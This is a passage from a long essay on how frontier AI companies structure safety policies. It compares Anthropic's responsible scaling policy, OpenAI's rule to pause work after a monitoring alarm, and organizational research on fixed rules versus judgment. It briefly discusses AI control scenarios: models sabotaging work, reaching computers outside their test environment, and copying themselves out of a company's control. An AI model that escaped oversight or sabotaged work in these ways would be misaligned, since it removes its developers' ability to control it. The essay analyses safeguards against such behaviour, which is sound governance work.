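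A little evidence has emerged since then. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects, which explore unusual ways to stop the most capable attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on October 6 the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. The system had to match or exceed everything found through Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find flaws, and in February the company was only moderately confident that it could do this. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and neither project tested whether the company would delay a profitable release to finish its safety work.

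### How the current policy works

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy begins with four capability thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that could lead to a later catastrophe. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research.

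For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. On new biological weapons, for instance, the company promises to extend its existing level 3 protections to more kinds of request. It recommends that every developer go further and make a strong argument that even well-funded groups could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security against state-backed attackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

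Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap contains more specific goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and public policy. These goals are public but not binding. The company can change them, though it says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it failed to reach it.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly released models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It describes the models' abilities and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last report and any Roadmap goals the company missed.

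Anthropic must publish its analysis of some models without waiting for the next report. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis of the new model. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

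The policy is much more precise about who approves these documents than about what they must conclude.

| Situation | Who must act |
|---|---|
| Any Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve it and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| The decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk | The board and the Trust must also approve the report |
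| The report covers a "highly capable" model, and the public version leaves out important information | At least one outside organization must review the full report |
| The Trust asks for an outside review | Anthropic must arrange one, in public or in private |
| The company wants to change the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust |

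A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated research threshold. The November declaration doesn't clearly settle whether any model has. It concerned expected future models, and Zinner notes that a day earlier the company had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Someone still has to decide whether the requirement for outside review now applies.

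The reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report without the commercial redactions in the public version, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The policy doesn't yet require them to finish before the executives decide.

Three further commitments depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting if it loses its lead. If strong evidence shows that all the rivals with such models can make the same argument about their own risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary. And if a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard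 that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to copy it, though it won't necessarily delay development or release to do so.

These commitments do not cover a close race in which at least one rival lacks good safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation, although it says it would strongly consider a pause even when no commitment requires one. It may also lack the evidence to tell which situation it is in, since companies know little about one another's unreleased models.

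### Rapid change and competition

In its policy, Anthropic attributes the change mainly to a collective action problem, because a company that pauses alone may let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Karnofsky says he was mainly correcting flaws in the design, though he also opposes a commitment to pause alone.

Competition is a separate objection to fixed gates from the risk of outdated tests or badly chosen safeguards. If Anthropic had no rivals, it would not lose ground by pausing, but it might still choose the wrong safeguards in advance or find that its tests had gone out of date. If several rivals' models improved very slowly, the companies could write good tests and choose sensible safeguards, but each might still refuse to stop unless the others did.

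Only the argument from rapid change concerns how well a policy fits an uncertain environment, which is the subject of contingency theory. The argument from competition supports fixed rules, provided they bind everyone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic really believes in the collective action problem, it should push harder for strong regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed legislation to control the pace of AI development. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

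Several of Karnofsky's points draw on both arguments. Pausing harms a company more when rivals are close behind, so competition adds to the pressure not to declare a threshold crossed. Protecting against state attackers is hard partly because capabilities are advancing so quickly and partly because Anthropic is unwilling to slow down alone to work on it. Rapid progress also makes competition worse, since a company that pauses for three months loses more ground when its rivals improve a great deal in that time.

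### What stops a company from doing nothing

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which Anthropic believed would leave it unable to do useful safety research. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures. They preferred the last option because they thought a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it would not follow in practice. Losing the promise also worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

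They also approved of the Risk Reports, which cover internal models and explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead. The company had not weakened its existing safeguards, and the Roadmap gave outsiders something more concrete to judge than the old policy's undefined higher levels.

But Williams and Freund also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but Anthropic will attract less attention if it admits in a report that the risk is high and defends the release. Other companies may use Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. Williams and Freund say Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, measures its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest it could at least have promised minimum staffing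 for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of very capable models.

The outside reviews Anthropic has arranged show why this matters. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In the August round, METR agreed that the risk was low, despite its doubts about the threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz noted in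 *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust could have requested a review of the August report but had not.

Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the new policy forces a company to write a good Risk Report or an ambitious Roadmap. He doesn't think any text could, because nobody yet understands the risks well enough to write detailed rules that would make a company safe even if nobody there cared about safety. A company that made its commitments only to look good would drop them as soon as they became hard to keep. In his view, these policies depend on some people inside each company taking them seriously.

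He also expects companies to face outside pressure. If several publish Risk Reports and Roadmaps, people can compare them, and a company with a poor one will look bad. He admits that the strength of this pressure depends on how worried people are about AI. It also depends on having comparable reports, and Williams and Freund observed in early 2026 that no frontier company besides Anthropic explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Until others do, readers can compare Anthropic's reports only with its own earlier ones and with whatever its reviewers are free to publish.

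## The case for a few fixed rules with judgment inside them

Anthropic's current policy fixes who approves a Risk Report and how often one appears, but leaves its conclusions to judgment. A third position in the debate is to divide the whole safety process this way deliberately. A company would fix who decides, when they review the evidence, who can stop work and what it publishes. It would leave open which tests to run and which safeguards to use, since those are most likely to go out of date.

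Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this combination for frontier AI companies. Much of the support for it comes from research on computer firms, factories and fire departments, so applying it to AI safety is an inference. Two works on AI governance come close to proposing it, in different ways.

### Computer firms that improvised within limits

In *The Art of Continuous Change* (1997), Brown and Eisenhardt studied how computer firms developed several products at once in a fast-changing market. They began with business units at nine firms, then compared three that managed their projects well with three that managed them badly. Between 1993 and 1995 they conducted 81 interviews with senior managers and people running single projects. At the three successful units, 20 of 21 projects were on time for their markets, compared with 2 of 19 at the other three.

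Brown and Eisenhardt found that the successful units had structures between rigid and loose, whereas Burns and Stalker's theory would suggest loose, organic ones. In each unit, specific people were responsible for a product's profits, definition and schedule. Each unit also had clear priorities, held regular meetings across projects, and moved to new products at set intervals. One, which the researchers called Midas, replaced its core product every 24 months. But engineers had a great deal of freedom in the design work itself. A developer at another successful unit said, "We fiddle right up until the very end."

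The weaker units went wrong in two ways. NewWave had a culture of breaking rules, with unclear responsibilities and meetings without agendas, and all six of its projects were behind schedule. Saturn and Wanderer had plenty of rules and divided each project into small steps with specifications and checkpoints, but nobody at either unit was responsible for what the product should be or whether it made money. One Saturn product sold a tenth of what managers expected because they never adjusted the original plan as the market changed.

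Saturn and Wanderer fixed the steps of the work but did not specify who was responsible for the result. An AI company could make the same mistake by specifying its tests in detail without naming anyone who must act when the results look worrying.

This evidence comes from only six units, which the researchers chose because they had done well or badly. Clear responsibilities may have produced the good results, or well-run units may have found it easier to keep responsibilities clear. The researchers also defined success as delivering suitable products on time, so the results are weak evidence about safety. Later researchers used a computer simulation to examine how much structure works best.

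Eisenhardt later studied, with Christopher Bingham, the rules of thumb that young technology firms develop as they enter new countries. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The power of simpler strategy*, these firms started with a few rules, added more, and later dropped some and made others more general. A Finnish firm had a rule to hire strong local staff using online resources. The rule worked in one country but failed in the United States. The firm kept the rule to hire strong locals but dropped the part about how to find them.

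A safety policy could develop in the same way, first requiring a particular set of biology questions and later requiring good evidence of what a novice could do with the model. But the Finnish firm could soon see whether its new staff were any good, whereas an AI company may not discover that a test was inadequate until someone has misused the model.

### Rules that help people do the work

Rules can differ in kind as well as in number. Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, tried to explain why some researchers had found that written procedures alienated employees while others had found that they reduced stress and confusion. Contingency theorists attributed the difference to the work, arguing that detailed procedures suit routine tasks and looser ones suit unusual tasks. Adler and Borys thought this explained only part of the difference, because employees' attitudes varied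 a great deal between organizations with similarly detailed rules and equally routine work.

They proposed that the effect depends on whether rules are enabling or coercive. Managers use coercive rules to force effort and obedience from people they don't trust. Enabling rules record what an organization has learned and help people deal with problems. Adler and Borys described four features of enabling rules, which they borrowed from research on the design of machines:

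- **Repair:** people can fix problems themselves and improve the procedure.
- **Internal transparency:** they can see how the procedure works and why it exists.
- **Global transparency:** they can see how their own task fits into the whole.
- **Flexibility:** they can use their skill and discretion instead of simply carrying out commands.

The photocopier is an example from machine design. In the 1970s, Xerox's copiers became so complicated that office workers walked away from paper jams. The company could not build a copier that never went wrong, so it redesigned the machine to show users what had happened and how to fix it. After that, jams caused much less trouble, even if they were just as common.

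Adler and Borys found similar differences between workplaces. At a company certified under the ISO 9000 quality standard, engineers wrote procedures and made workers sign them like contracts, and the workers secretly worked around them. At NUMMI, a California car plant that used Toyota's methods, workers timed their own jobs and wrote very detailed procedures with their supervisors. If a worker departed from a procedure, either the worker needed more training or the procedure needed to change.

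Enabling rules can therefore be precise, as long as the people who follow them understand their purpose and can get the rules corrected. The purpose of Anthropic's old level 3 security standard seems to have been unclear to staff, since Karnofsky reports that they disagreed about which insiders it was supposed to stop.

The distinction is less helpful for rules that restrain a company's leaders. Adler and Borys were mainly interested in employees who want to do their work well. An executive who wants to release a model has a reason to say that almost any burdensome rule needs repair. A rule meant to prevent this has to be somewhat coercive. Adler later argued in *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy* that even employees typically see bureaucracy as "simultaneously enabling and coercive."

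### Command at a fire

Firefighters have to combine rules with improvisation within minutes. In 2001, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts published a field study of a large fire department that used the incident command system, a widespread American method of organizing emergency work. Naikar and Elix (2016) describe the study's findings in *Integrated System Design*.

On paper the department has a strict hierarchy with specialized jobs and extensive procedures. At a fire, the first captain to arrive takes command, at least temporarily, and fills only the positions the emergency requires. Commanders add or close positions as the situation changes. The formal ranks stay the same, but a senior officer may temporarily defer to a junior colleague who knows more about the problem. If the plan isn't working, the team withdraws and regroups.

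Firefighters sometimes went further and broke a rule. One procedure prohibits teams from approaching a fire from opposite sides, because one team can push the fire into the other. A firefighter told Bigley and Roberts about an incident in which crews did this as their main tactic. According to Naikar and Elix, the department accepted such improvisation if it served the organization's goals and was unlikely to harm anyone. An AI company would find the second condition hard to apply, because its staff may disagree about whether a release is likely to cause harm.

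Research on nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electricity grids supports a fixed rule about who can stop work. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018), a short note summarizing this research, reports that in organizations that run such systems reliably, anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. An AI company could similarly let many employees stop a training run but allow only a few named people to restart it.

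Some evidence suggests that people don't use judgment when a rulebook tells them to. British firefighters have standard procedures for routine incidents but may depart from them in certain conditions, such as to save a life. Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, put 43 experienced incident commanders through two simulated emergencies. In one, five children had fallen down a remote sinkhole, and the guidance allowed commanders to depart from the procedure. In the other, a fire was contained in a single flat, and the standard procedure was appropriate.

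Ten commanders used their discretion at the sinkhole, compared with 23 at the flat fire. The sinkhole also caused more acute stress, which can make people rely more heavily on rules. The comparison isn't perfect, because departing from procedure carried different risks at each incident. One option at the sinkhole was to lower a firefighter with equipment that could not pull anyone back up, while one at the flat was to send in one crew without a second to protect it. Still, a safety policy should not depend on frightened people recognizing that the normal procedure no longer applies, so it would be better for stopping to be the normal procedure.

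### How specific to make each requirement

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply a similar idea to AI regulation. They advise lawmakers to decide how specific each requirement should be, instead of choosing between principles and rules for a whole system. That decision, they argue, depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows how to reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether developers' interests match the public's. They also consider who should fill in the details, which depends partly on who has the expertise and who can update the requirement quickly.

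They worked through nine safety practices from a British government paper and concluded that legal requirements to have a frontier safety policy and to test for dangerous capabilities should remain fairly general for now. Experts disagreed widely about which safeguards suited which capabilities, and the tests had no established best practices. Anthropic's trouble interpreting its biology tests suggests that such practices are still partly lacking.

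The answers to these questions can conflict. Poor understanding of a risk is a reason to keep a requirement general, but a conflict between a company's interests and the public's is a reason to make it specific. Schuett and colleagues assume that AI developers have such a conflict, so they recommend pairing general principles with close oversight by regulators and other outsiders. Their argument for leaving tests and safeguards open is much weaker for a voluntary policy that no outsider oversees.

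They expect AI requirements to become more specific as knowledge improves, but US nuclear regulation went the other way. Regulators started with specific requirements and began moving toward principles in the 1990s, after finding that the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Bingham's technology firms also made their rules more general with experience. Detailed rules probably work better than general ones when new cases resemble old ones, but not when new cases keep bringing surprises. If AI models continue to raise new problems, companies may have to wait a long time before they can write detailed rules for testing them.

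### Agreeing on responses before a crisis

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, existing policies include no clear response to a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself. Mengesha wants organizations to agree in advance on warning signs and responses.

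Under Mengesha's proposal, a public authority would run a Scenario Response Registry, and an independent panel would choose the scenarios. Each organization would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The plan would also explain how the organization gets from a warning sign to a decision, so that others could predict its response to an event that didn't quite match the scenario. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

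Each organization could still choose its own response, but it would have to choose before a crisis and tell the others. This matters most when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which people stopped cooperating when they were unsure where a catastrophic threshold lay, even though they wanted to avoid the catastrophe.

The registry is only a proposal, and Mengesha expects difficulties. Companies may resist precise triggers because vagueness gives them more room to bargain. They could file detailed plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out, and industry or officials could gain control over which scenarios are chosen. Filing a plan could also make an organization feel prepared when it isn't. Even the simplest version of the registry includes regular exercises, which would help expose empty plans.

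### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

In August 2026, OpenAI described a small rule of this type, which covers individual activities such as a training run or a test. It also disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

If OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

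Suppose that at 2:00 the teams receive an alarm that a model has reached a computer outside its test environment. By 2:20 an engineer has found a faulty log that probably explains the alarm. The explanation isn't conclusive, so at 2:30 they pause the test, even though most of them think nothing is wrong. If OpenAI had chosen the opposite default, the test would have continued until someone proved that the model had reached the outside computer.

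OpenAI has fixed who receives the alarm, how long they have and what they should do if they are still unsure. It has also fixed which work must be monitored, including any use of Astra with tools and all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol, another OpenAI model, use tools. People still have to judge whether the alarm is false, whether the evidence is conclusive and, because OpenAI's description of the rule gave no condition for resuming, when it is safe to resume.

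This default avoids much of the pressure that Karnofsky felt at Anthropic. OpenAI's teams don't have to declare that anything dangerous has happened, and pausing one activity is far less disruptive than pausing a company's main work. The default also suits people under stress, because they take the safe action if they can't reach a conclusion.

Teams could apply the rule more loosely as alarms become more common, even if its wording stays the same. In a hypothetical case, if the teams received 40 of these alarms a month and cleared nine in ten within half an hour, they would pause work four times. With 400 alarms, they would pause it 40 times, or more than once a day, and would be tempted to accept weaker evidence as conclusive. OpenAI also calls this its current implementation, so it may change the rule itself.

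### Which parts to fix

The table applies these ideas to a whole safety policy.

| Part of the policy | Fixed or open | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Fixed | Detailed procedures did not help Saturn and Wanderer when nobody was responsible for the result |
| When they review the evidence | Fixed | The review takes place even if nobody has noticed a problem |
| Who can stop work | Fixed | An emergency leaves no time to argue about authority |
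| What happens if they can't decide in time | Fixed, and work stops | Otherwise doubt and delay favor continuing |
| What the company publishes | Fixed | Otherwise the company can leave out bad news |
| Capability thresholds | Fixed in general terms | Staff need a shared idea of what is dangerous, but exact definitions soon go out of date |
| Tests | Open | Evaluators are still learning what works, and models outgrow the tests |
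| Safeguards | Open | Experts disagree about which protections suit which capabilities |
| How the company changes the policy | Fixed | Otherwise it can drop any of the other rules when they become inconvenient |

Fixed review dates do not require a fixed testing schedule, such as the three-month cycle that hurried Anthropic's evaluators. At Titan, one of the successful units Brown and Eisenhardt studied, managers met monthly to review written reports on all their projects, whatever stage each had reached. An AI company's decision-makers could review unfinished tests the same way, as long as the reports made clear what was still unknown.

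Anthropic's current policy already fixes several of the parts in the table, but it doesn't make stopping the default in a close race with less careful rivals.

### Whether the fixed part is trivial

A company could obey rules about meetings and publication and still release a dangerous model. The required executives could meet on schedule, read an alarming report, approve the release and publish their reasons. Supporters of gates could fairly object that such rules fix only the procedure.

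A fixed rule matters if it sometimes makes the company do something it would not otherwise have done. Naming the chief executive as the decision-maker changes little if the chief executive would have decided anyway. A duty to publish can do more, since people may avoid a decision they would be embarrassed to explain. The default to stop is the strongest of these rules because it makes the company give something up whenever the decision-makers remain unsure.

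For the third position to have any real effect, a company would need a similar default for releases. It could require named people to agree by the review date that the risk is acceptable, and hold the model back if they don't. That is a fixed gate, but it depends on people's judgment instead of a test score. A bad test alone couldn't clear a model for release, though executives eager to release it could still approve it if they were the ones named. The rule would be stronger if someone with nothing to lose from a delay also had to agree.

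### Who chooses what to fix

The managers Brown and Eisenhardt studied could write their own rules because they also suffered when products were late. An AI company would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has a reason to adopt fixed rules where they burden it little and rely on judgment where they would burden it a lot.

OpenAI's rules fit this pattern to some extent. The company expects a single suspicious activity to trigger an automatic pause, while its leadership uses judgment to decide whether to release a model. An innocent explanation is also possible, since a possible break-in needs a response within minutes and a release can wait for weeks of discussion. One rule isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

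Outsiders could decide which parts of a safety policy a company has to keep fixed. Mengesha would have an independent panel choose the scenarios, and Schuett and colleagues think legislation could be at least as specific as the safety commitments that 16 AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. Some laws already require companies to publish their policies. A regulator could also require companies to name in the policy someone with the power to stop training, and to explain what happens if the evidence is unclear. The regulator could check both without knowing how to measure a model's skill at biology.

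## Does a fast-changing environment call for less structure?

Karnofsky argued for flexible judgment based on his experience at Anthropic. Contingency theorists have studied a similar idea since the 1960s, mostly in organizations that make or sell products such as electronics, plastics and software. Their findings may not apply to AI safety, and they support looser structure less consistently than simple summaries of the theory suggest.

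### The early studies

In the 1950s, Burns and Stalker interviewed managers at about 20 British firms, many of them moving into electronics after the war. Only some adapted well to new technology and markets. Burns and Stalker observed that in mechanistic firms, which had fixed roles and a hierarchy, only the people at the top were supposed to understand the firm's whole situation. In the looser organic firms, the person who knew most about a problem took the lead.

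Burns and Stalker thought changing conditions favored organic firms because new problems often belong to nobody's existing job. One design engineer told them that when designers handed their work over completely to production, people played "tennis games" with the responsibility for anything that went wrong. Designers treated reports of unexpected faults as complaints from a colleague rather than as design problems. An AI company could have the same trouble if its evaluators passed a puzzling test result to the safeguards team and considered their own job finished.

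But a mechanistic firm doesn't necessarily run on written rules. In Burns and Stalker's example, how late an employee must be to count as late depends on what the boss thinks. An AI company whose chief executive alone decided whether each model was safe would have a rigid hierarchy and almost no fixed rules. The theory therefore doesn't fully match the choice between gates and judgment.

Organic firms also have drawbacks. Many managers felt anxious about what they were supposed to be doing and wanted their roles defined more clearly. These firms rely on shared beliefs and commitment to replace some of the control that hierarchy provides elsewhere, and Burns and Stalker assumed that people were committed to the firm's survival and growth. That commitment gives the public little protection if the firm could grow faster by risking other people's safety.

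Burns and Stalker did not think either type was better in general. They wrote that a firm may contain both or move back and forth between them, and that its leaders must first judge correctly how fast conditions are changing.

Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and environment*, found that parts of one firm can need different structures. They studied ten American firms (six in plastics, two in packaged food and two in containers) and judged their performance by changes in profits, sales and new products. Plastics firms faced the most uncertainty and container firms the least. But even within a plastics firm, the production department could plan its work far more precisely than the research laboratory could. Buteau, in *lessons from paul r lawrence and jay w lorsch*, lists four ways departments differed: how formal they were, whether managers focused on tasks or relationships, how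 far ahead they looked, and what goals they pursued.

The more successful plastics firms let their departments differ and worked hard to coordinate them, often through special teams. The more successful container firm could coordinate its departments mainly through its hierarchy. By analogy, an AI company might want strict procedures for the staff who control access to model weights and much looser ones for researchers inventing new tests. It would then need people whose job was to coordinate the two groups.

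In a 1972 study of what makes people feel uncertain when they make decisions, Robert Duncan examined 22 decision-making groups in three manufacturing and three research and development organizations. He distinguished the number of factors a group had to consider from how much those factors changed. People who faced many changing factors reported the most uncertainty, and change mattered more than the number of factors. But Duncan measured what people perceived, and executives can feel certain when they haven't noticed that their situation is changing.

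Jay Galbraith explained in the early 1970s why rules fail under uncertainty. An organization writes rules for the cases it expects and sends the exceptions up to a manager. This works until there are more exceptions than managers have time to handle. Suppose a safety team faces 100 questions a month and the company's leaders have time to settle ten. If the rules cover 95 questions, the leaders can handle the other five. If new kinds of model arrive and the rules cover only 70, the leaders receive 30 exceptions, and the backlog grows by 20 every month.

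Galbraith's suggested remedies include allowing more time or resources, giving units everything they need to work independently, improving the information that reaches managers, and letting people in different departments settle problems directly. The last resembles Burns and Stalker's organic firm, but allowing more time does not require looser rules. An AI company could hold back a release until its leaders had worked through the exceptions, which would combine a fixed gate with judgment about each unusual case.

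### Fast decisions and flexible projects

Later researchers looked at fast-moving industries. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) studied eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985. Researchers interviewed every member of each top management team and traced one or two major decisions from the first deliberate step to the final commitment. Executives at four firms took six weeks to four months to decide, while those at the other four took six to 18 months.

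The faster executives used more information than the slower ones. They followed current figures on orders, cash and engineering progress, and held an average of two and a half scheduled operations meetings a week, compared with one at the slower firms. They also considered several options at once, which gave them a fallback if their first choice failed. Long-range forecasts didn't seem to help. Executives at Omicron, one of the slow firms, spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends.

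The faster teams also had a standard way to settle disagreements. Everyone discussed the issue and tried to agree, and if they couldn't, the chief executive decided, often with the relevant vice president. At Presidential, a slow firm, everyone had to agree, which one executive said gave "everyone veto power." The team argued for a year about whether to develop a product with an American partner and decided only after several opponents had left.

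The faster teams structured their judgment with regular meetings, agreed measurements and a procedure for breaking deadlocks. One of them, Zap, made something like an if-then commitment. While choosing a business partner, its executives also set milestones that would trigger a sale of shares to the public.

A rule that several people must approve a release would create the kind of veto that delayed decisions at Presidential, but for a dangerous model the delay may be worth having. Eisenhardt concluded that fast decisions were associated with better performance, but called the evidence "tenuous" because so much else affects how a firm does. Sales grew between 1983 and 1984 at all four faster firms and at none of the slower ones, but two of the faster firms were making heavy losses. Eisenhardt also warned that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive might lead to fatal errors.

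Eisenhardt and Behnam Tabrizi then compared ways of developing products quickly in a 1995 study of 36 computer companies, summarized in AcaWiki's *Accelerating adaptive processes*. Some teams treated development as a series of predictable steps and tried to speed it up by planning carefully and compressing the steps. Others built and tested one version after another and learned as they went. The planned approach sped up work only in mature parts of the industry, while the experimental approach suited less predictable products.

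The experimental approach had its own structure, including frequent milestones and a powerful project leader. Eisenhardt and Tabrizi's results are evidence against trying to plan every step of an unfamiliar task, but not against fixing who is in charge or when the team must review its progress.

*Developing Products on "Internet Time"* (MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti, 2001) examines a case in which the fixed points were called gates. In a stage-gate process, managers divide a project into stages. At the gate after each stage, they decide whether to continue, and they settle the parts of the design that the next stage will build on. This works well in stable industries, but in the internet software business of the late 1990s, customers' needs and competitors' products could change before a team had finished.

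The researchers collected data on 29 completed projects at 17 firms, including web browsers from Netscape and Microsoft. A panel of 14 industry observers rated each product against its competitors on a seven-point scale. Project managers estimated how much of each product's functionality was complete when customers first saw a prototype and when they first received a working test version. One team released a test version with only 34% of the functionality complete.

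Teams that got customer feedback earlier made better products, and the timing of that feedback alone accounted for about 36% of the variation in quality. An analysis that also included resources, team experience and effort spent on overall product design accounted for about 54%. These are correlations, so they don't establish that early feedback caused the higher quality.

One firm had described one of its projects as successful and another as poorly executed. The first had closely followed its original design, while the second had kept changing as competitors added features. The panel rated the second project's product higher, and that project had also used fewer resources relative to its complexity.

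Flexible projects needed some things to stay fixed. Their designers had to divide the software so that engineers could change one part without disrupting the others. A manager at AltaVista, a search company, said its teams built interfaces to protect each module from changes elsewhere, even though this made the software less efficient. A safety policy could also fix the form in which evaluators report results to decision-makers, while leaving the evaluators free to change the tests.

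The evidence against stage-gates applies only partly to safety gates. Stage-gates work badly in fast-changing markets because they freeze the design too early, but a safety gate can stop a release while engineers keep changing the model and its safeguards. The findings of MacCormack and colleagues are therefore a better argument against fixing the list of tests and safeguards years ahead than against fixing a duty to stop. The software teams they studied also learned by giving customers unfinished products. If a model might help someone build a weapon, an AI company has to do much of that learning before a general release.

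### When new firms needed more structure

MacCormack and colleagues did not compare internet software with a stable industry, so they couldn't show that flexible development was especially useful where conditions changed quickly. In *Revisiting Burns and Stalker*, Sine, Mitsuhashi and Kirsch (2006) directly tested Burns and Stalker's prediction in the same sector. They examined new internet ventures from 1996 to 2001 and measured how formal the founding team's roles were, how specialized its members were, and how much of the team's effort went into administration. Contrary to the prediction, ventures that scored higher on these measures outperformed those with more organic structures in this new and turbulent market.

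The explanation draws on Arthur Stinchcombe's 1965 idea that new organizations suffer from a "liability of newness." An established firm can relax its formal rules and rely on experience, but people in a new firm are still learning their roles and have few habits of working together. Sine and colleagues limit their conclusion to new ventures in emerging industries, so Burns and Stalker could still be right about established firms.

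It can also fit with MacCormack and colleagues' findings, because a firm can give its staff clearly defined jobs and still let them change the product. The successful computer units that Brown and Eisenhardt studied did both.

Some AI companies are large and experienced, but safety policies date only from 2023, and companies are still working out what the people who apply them should do. If the liability of newness affects new functions inside established companies as it does new firms, which is speculative, safety teams should start with clear roles and add flexibility later. Investors may also have preferred formally organized ventures, so some of those ventures' better performance could have come from having more money.

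### A simulation of rules and improvisation

Real industries tend to be fast, confusing and unpredictable all at once, so researchers have trouble telling which of these properties calls for looser structure. Eisenhardt, for instance, defined high velocity as including both rapid change and sudden breaks. Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham (2009) separated these properties in a computer simulation in *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules*.

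The simulated organization faces a stream of business opportunities, each with ten features that can be 0 or 1. Each of the organization's rules fixes the action for some features and leaves the rest open. The organization improvises on the open features, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability. The amount of structure is the number of actions that a rule fixes.

In the example below, the rule fixes five actions, so its structure is 5.

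| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0 | ? | 1 | ? | 1 | 0 | ? | ? | ? | 0 |
| Action taken | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Match | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Seven of the ten actions match. If the opportunity requires at least six matches, the organization captures it and receives a payoff. If it requires eight, the attempt fails.

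Every action uses some of the organization's limited attention, and improvised actions use more because people have to work out what to do. When attention runs out, the organization must wait for the next time step. Each run lasts 200 steps, and the researchers averaged the total payoff over 30 or 50 runs for each setting.

They varied the environment along four dimensions, one at a time.

| Dimension | Meaning in the simulation | Low and high settings | Effect on performance | Effect on the best amount of structure |
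|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | How often new opportunities arrive | 0.6 and 1.4 per step, on average | Rises | None |
| Complexity | How many features the organization must get right | 4 and 8 | Falls | None |
| Ambiguity | The share of features it misperceives | None and 20% | Falls | Same best amount, with a wider range that works about as well |
| Unpredictability | How little pattern there is in the features | An 80–20 split between the two values, and a 50–50 split | Falls | Lower, with a narrower range that works |

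The researchers' examples are the internet boom for high velocity, green power for complexity, nanotechnology for ambiguity, and early wireless services for unpredictability.

### Why too little structure was the worse mistake

In the main experiment, performance was best when rules fixed three of the ten actions. It fell steeply with less structure and much more gently with more. With extra rules, the organization could capture fewer kinds of opportunity, but it saved attention and so could make more attempts.

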